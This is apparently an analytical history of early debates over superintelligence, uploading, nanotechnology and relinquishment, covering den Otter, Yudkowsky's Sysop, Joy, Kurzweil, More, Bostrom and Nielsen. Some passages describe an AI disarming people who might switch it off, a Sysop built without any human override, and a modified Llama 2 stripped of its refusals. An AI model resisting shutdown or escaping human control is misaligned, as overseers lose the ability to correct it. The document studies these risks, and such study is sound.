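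The AI would also need a conscience, and Yudkowsky put the odds of that at 50 per cent, a compromise between the 10 per cent he believed on some days and the 70 per cent he believed on others. He argued that even 10 per cent would be humanity's best chance. He also admitted some worry about people misusing AI, and wondered whether any technology that could save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. Den Otter noted that Yudkowsky had changed his views radically before and might do so again. Within a few years, Yudkowsky had come to see AI as the greater danger.

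### Whether a superintelligence would tolerate company

Den Otter put the odds that a superintelligence would be kind to humans well below 50 per cent. Den Otter argued that people cooperate because evolution made them weak and dependent on one another. A superintelligence would not need to cooperate, and it would see each human as a possible rival, since any human might upload and become a superintelligence too.

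Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute, objected that this treated the world as a zero-sum game, in which one party can gain only what another loses. By the same reasoning, he argued, adults should keep children ignorant to avoid competition from them. He thought a richer and better-educated Africa would add greatly to the world's ideas, goods and services. Superintelligences, he thought, would likewise gain from more minds to trade with, and total control was undesirable even for whoever had it.

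Den Otter answered with a crude calculation of what peers would be worth to a mind that could redesign itself, add computing power at will and live indefinitely. Such a mind would get nothing from them that it could not produce alone. They would also use resources and might have conflicting goals, so their value to it would be negative, and a rational mind would try to limit their number.

More was right that a party that is better at everything can still benefit from trade, because leaving some work to others saves it time. But those gains do not guarantee that the weaker party survives. If the land and energy that support a human could instead support a machine that does far more work, a purely self-interested superintelligence would prefer the machine. Hanson's uploads raise a milder version of the same problem, in which workers who cost more than they can earn lose their livelihoods.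 More's reply is therefore strongest for minds only somewhat superior to ours.

Yudkowsky accepted den Otter's claim that a superintelligence would not need peers, but disputed the assumption that it would be selfish. He said selfishness was a product of evolution, and an AI would not have it unless somebody put it there. He agreed that survival is a useful step towards most goals but denied that this makes it a goal in itself. If an AI's purpose was to help people flourish, it would make no sense for it to destroy them to protect that purpose. Den Otter accepted the logic but feared that a rapidly changing mind might lose its original purpose through a glitch or for some reason nobody could foresee. Even without a glitch, if survival is useful for most goals, as Yudkowsky conceded, a mind with almost any purpose other than helping people flourish would have some reason to disarm people who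 might switch it off.

Although More expected cooperation to be beneficial, he agreed with den Otter on policy. He said that some superintelligences might want to wipe people out, and that it would be better to face them from a position of strength. He wasn't sure how far anyone could change the relative pace of research, but he wanted to "*become* something better" and favoured improving human minds over building independent ones.

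### Uploading everyone at once

Den Otter had opened the July thread by calling the AI-first strategy "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Den Otter proposed instead to develop uploading and then upload everyone in the project at the same moment, so that nobody got a head start. Den Otter later added that the team would test the procedure on rodents, dogs and monkeys, and that an ordinary computer program would run the final sequence. The uploads might be shot into space in separate capsules or share one computer, where they could fight, merge or reach an agreement. AI would be a last resort, for instance if grey goo was already eating the planet.

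Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail even if there were time for it. He argued that nobody could keep thousands of minds growing at exactly the same speed. Human minds are messy and did not evolve to handle changes to their basic architecture, so he expected a high risk of destructive insanity and called the first uploads suicide volunteers. He said he would trust an AI over an upload, or even over himself. When Den Otter suggested that an upload could run slowed-down copies of itself, try new settings on them, and then end or absorb each copy, Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind.

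Den Otter was prepared to slow AI down so that uploading could come first. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the delay, and compared the plan to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He thought a delay might improve the odds of uploading relative to AI, but would do much more to improve the odds of nanowar relative to both. He expected that, without his own efforts, nanowar would come first, then AI, then uploading. He backed AI because it was the first of the three that he wanted, and said he would have been a big fan of uploading if it had been closer.

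Den Otter asked why, in that case, Yudkowsky did nothing to stop nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that attacking its developers would turn away everyone who might help him and invite retaliation against AI researchers. He also said he could not prevent nanotechnology, only keep it from the people he was able to influence, who were probably the safest ones to have it.

### The "Sysop" and the odds of survival

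In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an arrangement meant to satisfy both himself and den Otter. A seed AI would grow into what he called a Sysop, after the system operators who run computer networks. The Sysop would let anyone, including den Otter, upload and improve themselves, but would stop them from harming one another. To do that, it would have to stay more intelligent than all of them and control their access to the physical world.

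Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. He argued that the list would be outraged if a government proposed to fit everyone with a chip that corrected harmful behaviour, and that the Sysop's greater intelligence did not make a similar arrangement acceptable. Yudkowsky answered that people distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible, and an AI had not. He had considered giving the programmers an override but decided that the anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of leaving it out. He claimed that if the Sysop did not turn on people in its first few hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter replied that a few hours might be thousands or even millions of years of experience for such a mind, which gave it plenty of time to change.

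Yudkowsky then tried to settle the matter with numbers. He put the chance that a Sysop would work at 30 per cent or more, and the chance that any given person would successfully upload without one at 0.1 per cent or less. He wrote that everything else was irrelevant. When den Otter asked where the figures came from, Yudkowsky admitted he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". He derived the 0.1 per cent from symmetry, arguing that if a thousand people upload together and only one can end up on top, each has one chance in a thousand.

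That derivation assumes the point in dispute, because den Otter expected the uploads to reach some kind of compromise. Let *p* be the chance that they make a lasting peace. If they otherwise fight until one is left, each member's chance of survival is

*p* + (1 − *p*)/1000.

This equals 0.1 per cent only when *p* is zero, and it overtakes Yudkowsky's 30 per cent when *p* is about 30 per cent. But the group must complete the upload before a nanowar or somebody else's AI intervenes. If the chance of finishing in time is below 30 per cent, den Otter's plan is worse than Yudkowsky's by these figures, even if peace is certain.

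Yudkowsky gave a good reason to doubt that a thousand superintelligences would keep the peace. If attack is easier than defence, they cannot rely on promises and would need something to enforce a treaty. He argued that the enforcer would have to be a Sysop. Den Otter suggested mutual deterrence, then partly gave way and said the main question was how intelligent the enforcer should be. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a dumb enforcer, since an AI clever enough for the job would also see the need to improve itself.

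### The plan's decision rule

*The Plan to Singularity* gives a general method for choosing between actions, which is to estimate the probability of each action's possible outcomes, multiply each probability by the outcome's value, and add up the results. In the plan's example, action A1 has a 30 per cent probability of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent probability of leading to a Singularity. For action A2, the probabilities are 20 per cent and 45 per cent.

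To finish the sum, suppose that a Singularity is worth +1, a nanowar is worth −*L* and anything else is worth 0:

- A1 = 0.50 − 0.30*L*
- A2 = 0.45 − 0.20*L*

A2 lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of a nanowar by ten. It is better when 0.10*L* is greater than 0.05, so *L* must be greater than 0.5, meaning that a nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good.

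Valuing every Singularity at +1 leaves out den Otter's worry that the superhuman mind might be hostile. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this, since it requires only that such a mind exist and have enough power to prevent catastrophe. If half of all Singularities are worth +1 and the other half kill everyone, at a value of −*L*, then A1 comes to 0.25 − 0.55*L* and A2 to 0.225 − 0.425*L*. A2 is now the better choice when *L* exceeds 0.2. Taking the danger of AI into account therefore makes it easier to justify A2, which lowers the risk of war but also makes a Singularity less likely.

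The value of 0 for everything else also matters, because 20 per cent of futures under A1 and 35 per cent under A2 contain neither event. Yudkowsky did not believe that such futures could last. He wrote that life as we know it would end either when people blew themselves up or when they invented better minds. If *s* is the share of these futures that eventually reach a Singularity, the total chance of a Singularity is 0.50 + 0.20*s* under A1 and 0.45 + 0.35*s* under A2, so A2 is better only if *s* is more than one-third. The size of *L* no longer matters, because every future without a Singularity ends in nanowar.

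If *s* is 30 per cent, the highest chance Yudkowsky gave humanity in 1999, A1 comes out ahead by 56 per cent to 55.5. That margin is far too small to act on, and the plan says to distrust the method when small changes in the estimates would reverse the result. But the calculation shows how someone terrified of nanowar could still favour speed over caution, since delay is attractive only to people who think the extra time will probably end well.

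The plan applies the same reasoning to den Otter's preference for uploading. Even if minds that began as human are likely to be nicer than AIs, sabotaging AI research might still be a mistake, because a fight between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. This argument rules out only those attempts to favour uploading whose added risk of nanowar outweighs the benefit of nicer minds. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* later developed the case for putting AI before nanotechnology.

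### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology already had too great a head start, so the plan included a fallback. Its first priority was the survival of the species, ahead of any individual, including the people carrying out the plan. Part of humanity would live in survival stations, probably in space, that could support life indefinitely and hold enough people to grow into a viable culture. The stations had to be ready before military nanotechnology was, and well away from the fighting. He reasoned that as long as intelligent life survived somewhere in the solar system, somebody would eventually build an AI.

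The previous summer, he had predicted that military goo would come three months after the first assembler and spaceships six months after it, so a project that began with the first assembler would probably be too late. The plan therefore called for "design-ahead", doing as much of the engineering as possible before assemblers existed. He thought even a single paper on a station's requirements would be an improvement.

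Yudkowsky considered another kind of design-ahead the most effective response. Programmers would write a "brute-force" seed AI in advance but not run it until molecular machines could build enormously powerful computers. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done to beat Garry Kasparov. He expected such computers to be among the first products of nanotechnology, so the AI might start soon after the first assembler. But its designers could not test it at full power until the emergency had begun, so they would be taking the coin-flip on its motives when they had the least time to study the result.

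If that failed, the plan was to attach tiny devices to the neurons of a living brain, in the hope of creating someone clever enough to write the AI or otherwise rescue the situation. Yudkowsky acknowledged that weapons would probably come first, because machines that can work safely inside a body are much more advanced than weapons that work in the open air. He also suggested using brain imaging to train people to notice when they were rationalising, which might make them harder to corrupt. A desperate government might hand over its nanotechnology to people with a reputation for being hard to corrupt, though he considered this a fringe possibility.

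The last contingency was a nuclear war set off by nanotechnology or by the prospect of it. Yudkowsky expected some people to survive such a war, which would set civilisation back by perhaps ten to fifty years, and then to face the same race between AI and nanotechnology. He wanted to store what people had learned about AI and computer hardware somewhere likely to survive, perhaps in Australia, along with a time capsule that could last a thousand years. He thought the second race would otherwise favour nanotechnology, because a global computer network would be much harder to rebuild than a single laboratory.

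## 2000: Bill Joy's warning and the claim that danger grows with promise

While den Otter and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list, Bill Joy, a much better-known technologist, took similar fears to the general public. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had been the principal designer of Berkeley Unix. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", the cover article of *Wired* magazine for April 2000, he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could wipe out humanity, and proposed giving up some of the research.

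Joy's category of robotics included machines more intelligent than people, so it largely overlaps with advanced AI. But his list includes genetic engineering rather than uploading. Joy doubted that people could survive a move into silicon. He told Casey Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that it was fanciful to expect an improved silicon-based human to be anything like us, and that silicon life left to evolve would not stay human for long.

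### Why Joy thought nuclear weapons were easier to control

Joy had made a shorter version of the argument in an October 1999 talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). He observed that the great weapons of the twentieth century often required large plants, such as those for processing uranium, or knowledge that few people had. He expected the new technologies to be small, portable, and usable by small groups.

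Joy grouped the three partly because he thought each was becoming a branch of computing. Biologists hoped eventually to design organisms on computers instead of through laboratory experiments, and nanotechnology and robotics already depended heavily on computation. He told Walker that as more of the work became computational, the barrier to entry would fall very low and finally disappear. He expected computers by 2029 to be a million times more powerful than the personal computers of 1999.

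All of them could also produce things that copy themselves. People have to build and set off every bomb, but a flu virus copies itself, so the harm can grow far beyond the original act.

In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview from the same month as the article, Joy listed seven differences that would make these technologies harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. Progress is very fast. Self-copying lets one person have a wide effect, and nobody can recall a deadly organism once it is loose. The technologies are commercial rather than military, and will create great wealth. Anyone with a powerful enough personal computer can use them. They blur the line between machines and living things, and it is extremely hard to predict what they will do.

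Easy access and self-copying are much more dangerous together than either would be alone. Joy pointed out that a defence has to be perfect, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts. If two governments make one attempt each, there is a 98 per cent chance that it stops both. If a hundred people make one attempt each, the chance of stopping them all is only about 37 per cent. When the weapon is an ordinary bomb, each failure destroys at most a city, but a single failure against a weapon that copies itself might destroy everything.

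Joy was less consistent about who would cause the disaster. He told Salon that the danger was "crazy people" who could design diseases on their own computers, and that he wasn't worried about commercial companies. But he told Walker that he worried more about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous outcome than about a James Bond megalomaniac. These dangers need different remedies, because restricting a dangerous tool to respectable companies would keep it away from most murderers but wouldn't stop a company from making an honest mistake with it.

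Joy called his general remedy relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was vague about how it would work. He told Salon that society would have to restrict people's actions, the information or the tools. One idea was a secret patent, which would let a company profit from its work on a virus without publishing the details. He immediately added that this could make the situation worse, because people might be tried for infringing patents they were not allowed to read.

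Joy wanted the discussion to start early. In a passage that appears in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*, he wrote that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had begun roughly 15 years too late. He also thought people could choose their future. At a Stanford forum, the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued that intelligent machines would be a higher form of evolution, and that people should be proud to create them even if the machines wiped them out. Joy replied that societies had long ago stopped leaving such matters to natural selection. Business might be more efficient if the poor starved in the streets, but most Western countries have decided not to allow it.

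### Kurzweil's reply and the case against giving up research

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed with most of the warning and had helped to prompt it. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. He expected self-copying nanomachines to be at least ten years away and probably more than twenty. But he rejected Joy's remedy because he thought the promise and the danger came from the same knowledge. The techniques that would let an ordinary biotechnology laboratory treat cancer would also let it make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb.

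In support, Kurzweil quoted a long passage claiming that modern technology is a single system, so people can't keep the good parts and discard the bad. He then revealed that its author was Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy had quoted Kaczynski too, and The Register (2000) reported that sensationalists had seized on the quotation. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the good and bad parts can't be separated, but he didn't think the harm outweighed the benefit. He argued that few people in 2000 would want to return to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives of two centuries earlier.

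Kurzweil therefore disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He thought nobody could abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it was the continuation of countless separate efforts to make things smaller. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up technological progress "economic suicide". He also thought a ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to people such as terrorists. He preferred to give up particular designs, starting with machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also recommended Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator has to receive its copying instructions from a secure central server, so it can't keep copying itself if the server stops sending them.

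Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. They copy themselves, and people once feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through. Yet he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers and networks. He conceded that computer viruses do not usually kill anyone, but said this strengthened his argument, because people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that killed people.

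The example is less reassuring than he suggested. Programmers learned to stop computer viruses by studying one outbreak after another, and they could restore damaged machines from backups. The first outbreak of a lethal enough replicator might leave nobody to learn from it. A low average loss is also weak evidence about the worst case. A technology could do one unit of damage a year against 1,000 units of benefit for fifty years, then destroy civilisation in the next.

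Max More was harsher, calling relinquishment unworkable and unethical in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that offered medicine, wealth and military power. If only the responsible ones agreed, they would disarm themselves and leave the technology to everyone else. He wanted open societies to speed up development instead, while working on defences.

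More's practical objection compares *h*, the risk of catastrophe if everyone carries on, with *k*, the risk if only the responsible developers stop. If a campaign for relinquishment has a chance *r* of stopping everybody, and if that would remove the risk, the campaign leaves a risk of (1 − *r*)*k*. It helps only if *r* is greater than 1 − *h*/*k*. With invented figures of 30 per cent for *h* and 40 per cent for *k*, the campaign needs more than a 25 per cent chance of complete success. More put that chance at practically zero. But he also assumed that *k* is larger than *h*, which is doubtful if careless developers depend on discoveries made by careful ones. In that case, even partial restraint could slow everybody down and lower the risk.

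More's ethical objection was that delay kills people. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction", one person at a time. Over 50 million people were dying each year in 2000, so if a ten-year delay postponed a complete cure for death by ten years, over 500 million more people would die. Extinction would have killed the six billion people then alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. More would still have resisted this calculation, since he held that survival alone was not enough and that the search for knowledge had a value of its own.

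Other critics doubted that anyone could draw up or enforce the list of forbidden research. In excerpts printed in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos observed that people still can't say whether cars have been good for society on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. Vinge, in a comment in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, was wary of any ban that the authorities could enforce only with the kind of technology they had banned. Such a ban would leave the police with the most dangerous tools.

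In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) thought that Joy had made self-copying look too easy. Von Neumann had described the logic of a self-copying machine half a century earlier, and nobody had built one that could live off its surroundings. If engineers ever built one, they could probably design it so that it could not mutate. Toth-Fejel thought the real problem was malice, as it is in computer security, and conceded that people were already vulnerable to engineered microbes.

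In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) objected to how Joy predicted the future. Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid thought he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology. In 1940 a physicist had promised that uranium would soon heat every home, and as late as 1974 experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. Costs, technical problems and public protest kept the number to about 100. Genetically modified food had recently met similar resistance. The company behind StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from licensing it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it contaminated other crops.

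These brakes work on people who need customers, investors or permission. A company can't sell food that nobody will eat, but a lack of customers wouldn't stop someone who wants to release a plague. Brown and Duguid's argument is therefore a much better answer to Joy's fear of the careless business than to his fear of the lone killer. Their scepticism about forecasts could also mislead. They listed computers that understand ordinary language among the inventions that were always said to be coming soon, and those computers are now in daily use.

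### Four versions of the claim

Joy and Kurzweil both thought that technologies with great promise carried great danger. The mathematician John von Neumann had made a similar point about useful techniques in a 1955 essay, which Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, quotes at length: "the more useful they could be, the more unstabilizing their effects can also be". The idea can mean at least four things:

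1. The same capability can serve good and bad ends.
2. Greater power makes the best possible outcome better and the worst possible outcome worse.
3. Expected harm rises in step with expected benefit.
4. No technology can save the world without first being able to destroy it.

Almost any field of research can serve both good and harmful ends, but many of the products of research serve mainly one or the other. A smallpox vaccine has hardly any harmful use, except perhaps to protect an army that plans to spread smallpox, and a landmine has hardly any peaceful use. But scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice accidentally created a much deadlier form of mousepox. Nielsen cites this case because of the fear that somebody could alter human smallpox in a similar way. Chemists discovered the first nerve agents while looking for insecticides. Kurzweil was therefore right that giving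 up a field means giving up its benefits, so it makes sense to look for individual products and experiments that people can give up with little loss.

Greater power does not always widen the range of outcomes. Vaccination campaigns wiped out smallpox, which had killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. In 1955, batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. That harm was tiny beside the benefit of vaccines, and making a vaccine more effective does not make its worst accident correspondingly worse. A bomb designed to poison the whole planet would have an appalling worst outcome and no good one unless it deterred a war. The claim that danger grows with promise is most plausible for assemblers and superintelligence, because people could direct either at almost any goal. An assembler that can build medical devices inside the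 body could probably build weapons there too.

The third claim would be the most useful if it were true, because people could then estimate a technology's danger from its promise. It is also the least plausible, since harm depends on much more than power. A rough formula for the expected yearly loss from deliberate misuse is

*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*) × *L*,

where *N* is the number of people who have the technology, *a* is the average number of attacks each makes in a year, *d* is the share of attacks that defences stop, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. More power may increase *L*, but the other quantities can move either way. If a technology becomes twice as destructive while licensing cuts the number of people who have it to a tenth, the expected loss falls by 80 per cent.

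In practice, a technology's danger can be out of proportion to its promise in either direction. Enriching uranium with lasers might make nuclear electricity slightly cheaper but could also make it easier to produce material for bombs, so Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), thinks it sensible to discourage the research. Passenger jets, by contrast, became much safer as they became more useful. Nielsen recalls that three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year. Airlines stopped buying them, and other manufacturers learned from the crashes.

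Defences can change which technologies are catastrophic. A pathogen that would destroy one population may do little to another that is already immune. Nielsen similarly argues that the order of inventions matters, and that long-range missiles would have been less dangerous if somebody had built an effective missile shield before many countries acquired them.

The formula also leaves out the danger from an AI's own aims. Two equally capable superintelligences could have very different expected results if one cared about people and the other did not. An AI with good aims might also reduce misuse by refusing to help a murderer. Nielsen warns against relying on this because he thinks the fundamental issue is how much power a system confers. In his view, an obedient superintelligence working for a doomsday cult could be as dangerous as a rogue one. People can also remove an AI's restraints. In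 an experiment he describes, an ordinary version of the language model Llama 2 usually refused to help participants obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but an altered version gave some of them nearly all the key information.

The fourth claim is a firmer version of the worry Yudkowsky had raised with den Otter in 1999. It is false as a general rule. Manufacturers replaced CFCs, refrigerants that were damaging the ozone layer, with substitutes that had faults of their own but could not have destroyed the world. The smallpox vaccine could not have destroyed the world either.

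A worry close to Yudkowsky's does apply to a defence meant to stop every possible attacker. Drexler's active shield would need to find and overpower hostile machines anywhere, and the Sysop would have to remain more powerful than everybody it protected. The same power could be used against people, either by whoever controlled the defence or by the defence itself, depending on its aims. A technology that removes only one known threat can be much less powerful.

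### Black balls and the vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom proposed a way to think about these dangers without assuming they grow with the benefits. He compared invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they can't put a ball back.

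Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough to make one. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. This world is far more dangerous than ours only because almost anyone can make a bomb. The explosions are no larger, and nuclear energy need not be any more useful.

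The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide variety of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

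Easy nuclear weapons are the case closest to Joy's fears. Bostrom also considers a "safe first strike", the instability that Gubrud had feared. A reliable way to track missile submarines might create it. In "worse global warming", millions of people each have an ordinary reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. A disaster might also come from bad luck in an experiment that everyone reasonably thought safe. American scientists expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misunderstood how one ingredient would behave.

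Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. A good record so far provides limited reassurance. Suppose people start by treating every possible share of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely, and then make *n* major inventions without drawing one. The standard formula gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* are also safe. After 10,000 safe inventions, the risk from the next one is only about 0.01 per cent, but the risk from the next 10,000 together is about 50 per cent. The estimated risk would be lower for someone who thought there was a good chance that the urn held no black balls, and higher for someone who expected later inventions to be more powerful.

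Bostrom's view of relinquishment is closer to Kurzweil's than to Joy's. He considers a halt to all invention unrealistic and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favours giving up particularly dangerous lines of work. He also supports differential technological development, though he doubts it can solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage indefinitely.

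Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help much. If one person in a million would do so regardless of punishment, a population of eight billion would include about 8,000 such people. Halving that number would help only if 8,000 were enough to devastate civilisation and 4,000 were not. Since the number needed could be anywhere from one to many thousands, he suggests that halving the group might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

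Bostrom therefore considers surveillance that could stop nearly every attack while it is being prepared. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer if it detects suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. This surveillance would not prevent a first strike by a government, so he also sees a need for much stronger global governance.

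This proposal is the kind of general defence that could ruin the world it was meant to save. A government that could stop anyone from secretly preparing mass murder could also stop anyone from secretly preparing to remove it from power. Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing about these drawbacks. Before accepting such a system, people would need to compare the chance of a black ball with the chance of a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, and he estimates neither.

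### Accelerating safety first

Nielsen, a scientist who had worked on AI and come to doubt whether he should, looked for a less drastic answer. He thinks science will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. But he also notes that violence between individuals declined over the past four centuries even as they gained enormous power, because shared norms and institutions increased safety faster than technology reduced it. He thinks people have to keep repeating this achievement, and criticises enthusiasts who treat it as automatic.

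Nielsen uses "coceleration" to mean speeding up both safety and new capabilities, provided there is always enough safety. Companies will provide some of it. They make aircraft safer because crashes frighten passengers away, but they have much less reason to prevent harm that is slow, hard to see or spread across everyone. He therefore wants governments and new institutions to supply the safety that markets don't provide. For example, he proposes studying a tax on dangerous AI, though he admits nobody knows how to measure the danger.

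The screening of synthetic DNA orders illustrates this kind of defence and its limits. Firms in an international consortium, which handle about 80 per cent of orders, compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous pathogens, check the customer, and refuse suspicious orders. The screening is voluntary and fairly easy to evade, and it does not cover the remaining suppliers. The list could also give an attacker ideas. Nielsen points out that defence often creates such hazards. For example, the FBI concluded that the man who posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001 was a researcher in the army's biodefence programme.

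For threats that only surveillance could stop, Nielsen suggests using cryptography to limit the watchers' power. A DNA company could keep encrypted records of its orders that neither it nor the screening service could routinely read. If a new pathogen appeared, an independent authority could issue the digital equivalent of a search warrant, unlock any matching record and identify the customer. This system would be much narrower than Bostrom's Panopticon, but it would help only after the pathogen had appeared. Nielsen calls beneficial surveillance "an idea of last resort" and is not sure it is possible.

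The best-known programme for putting defence first is "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in November 2023. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In "d/acc: one year later", from January 2025, he considered what to do if superintelligence arrived before those defences were ready. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would be a temporary form of relinquishment, and it would face More's objection that everyone has to take part. It might be easier to enforce than a ban on an idea, though, because governments can find large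 data centres.

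## 2001 and 2002: the argument that AI should come before nanotechnology

Buterin's idea of slowing AI until defences are ready reverses the advice that Yudkowsky gave in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). Both wanted superintelligence to come early because they expected a safe one to be the best defence against nanotechnology. They did not reach this conclusion independently, since each cites the other's work.

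### Why Yudkowsky set aside AI's own safety

In 1999 Yudkowsky had told den Otter that AI was the lesser danger because an AI could have a conscience. He still thought so in 2001, but he now called the comparison "logically beside the point". He argued that if people are going to face both technologies, they should ask how much success with one would help with the other. Success with nanotechnology would leave the risk from AI largely unchanged, because an assembler can't give a superintelligence good aims, whereas a successful AI would provide expert help before the first replicators appeared.

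The same reasoning applies to someone who plans to learn both swimming and sailing. It makes sense to start with swimming, because a sailor who can swim is safer, whereas knowing how to sail does little to prevent drowning in a swimming lesson. This holds even if the swimming lessons are more dangerous than the sailing. It may not hold if the person could give up one of the activities or wait for a better swimming teacher.

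Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger if the Friendly AI is a Sysop, which could prevent nanotechnological attacks altogether, than if it is only about as clever as a person. He also considered a world in which AIs of the weaker kind take ordinary jobs. A Friendly AI employed in nanotechnology could then work enthusiastically on defences and refuse to design weapons. That would put defences ahead only if weapon makers needed its help, and they might manage with human engineers or find an AI that did not refuse.

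Yudkowsky expected people to resist the argument, because accepting it means choosing to face a danger. He thought that someone who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable may choose badly between them. In his example, one option carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. The other offers a 5 per cent chance of escaping all risk and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. Someone desperate to escape all risk may prefer the second option, even though its overall risk of catastrophe is 85.5 per cent.

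### Computing power and the case for hurrying

The argument so far would allow people to wait until they knew how to make an AI safe, provided that AI still came before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted to hurry partly because computer chips were getting faster. In March 2001 a single chip could perform about a billion operations per second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. He thought more computing power would make an AI easier to build, because the builders wouldn't need to be as clever. But he saw no obvious reason why it would make it easier to ensure that an AI was Friendly, which he regarded as a problem of design and understanding.

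He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line, far above human ability in 2001 but slowly falling towards a row of peaks that represented the best research projects. The first AI appears when the line touches the highest peak. The intelligence needed to work out a theory of Friendliness stays at about the same height. He hoped that if AI arrived while it still took a genius to build one, the builders would understand Friendliness too. After more years of progress in chips, any good hacker might be able to build an AI without understanding Friendliness, and eventually somebody might create one by accident.

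Yudkowsky also feared that extra computing power would give careless projects an advantage. He predicted that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the work, so a careful project would lose little time to its rivals. But with vast computing power, developers could use directed evolution, repeatedly generating many programs and keeping the ones that perform best. Friendliness would then become the largest part of the programmers' work, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. If each project had a 3 per cent chance of skipping Friendliness, for instance, the chance that none did would be about 74 per cent with ten projects and 5 per cent with a hundred.

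This forecast has proved partly right. Companies did create advanced AI by training it with enormous amounts of computing power, which is closer to the evolution he feared than to the hand-built design he planned. But the computers cost so much that the number of leading projects stayed well below a hundred.

Yudkowsky concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after computers became powerful enough for any AI. He did not want to slow the development of computer hardware, because other technologies would then gain on AI. He also opposed laws against AI, which he expected to slow AI research much more than chip development and to leave fringe groups and rogue states in the lead. He thought regulators could not enforce Friendliness, just as a law could not make a bad programmer write well-organised code. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers reaching AI first,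 since they were the most likely to understand the problem. He recognised that this might fail if money mattered more than talent.

His own policy was "selective support", which meant choosing a technology and speeding it up. He argued that each new supporter of a technology helps a little, whereas a campaign for a ban achieves nothing until it has enough power to enforce one.

### Bostrom's ranking

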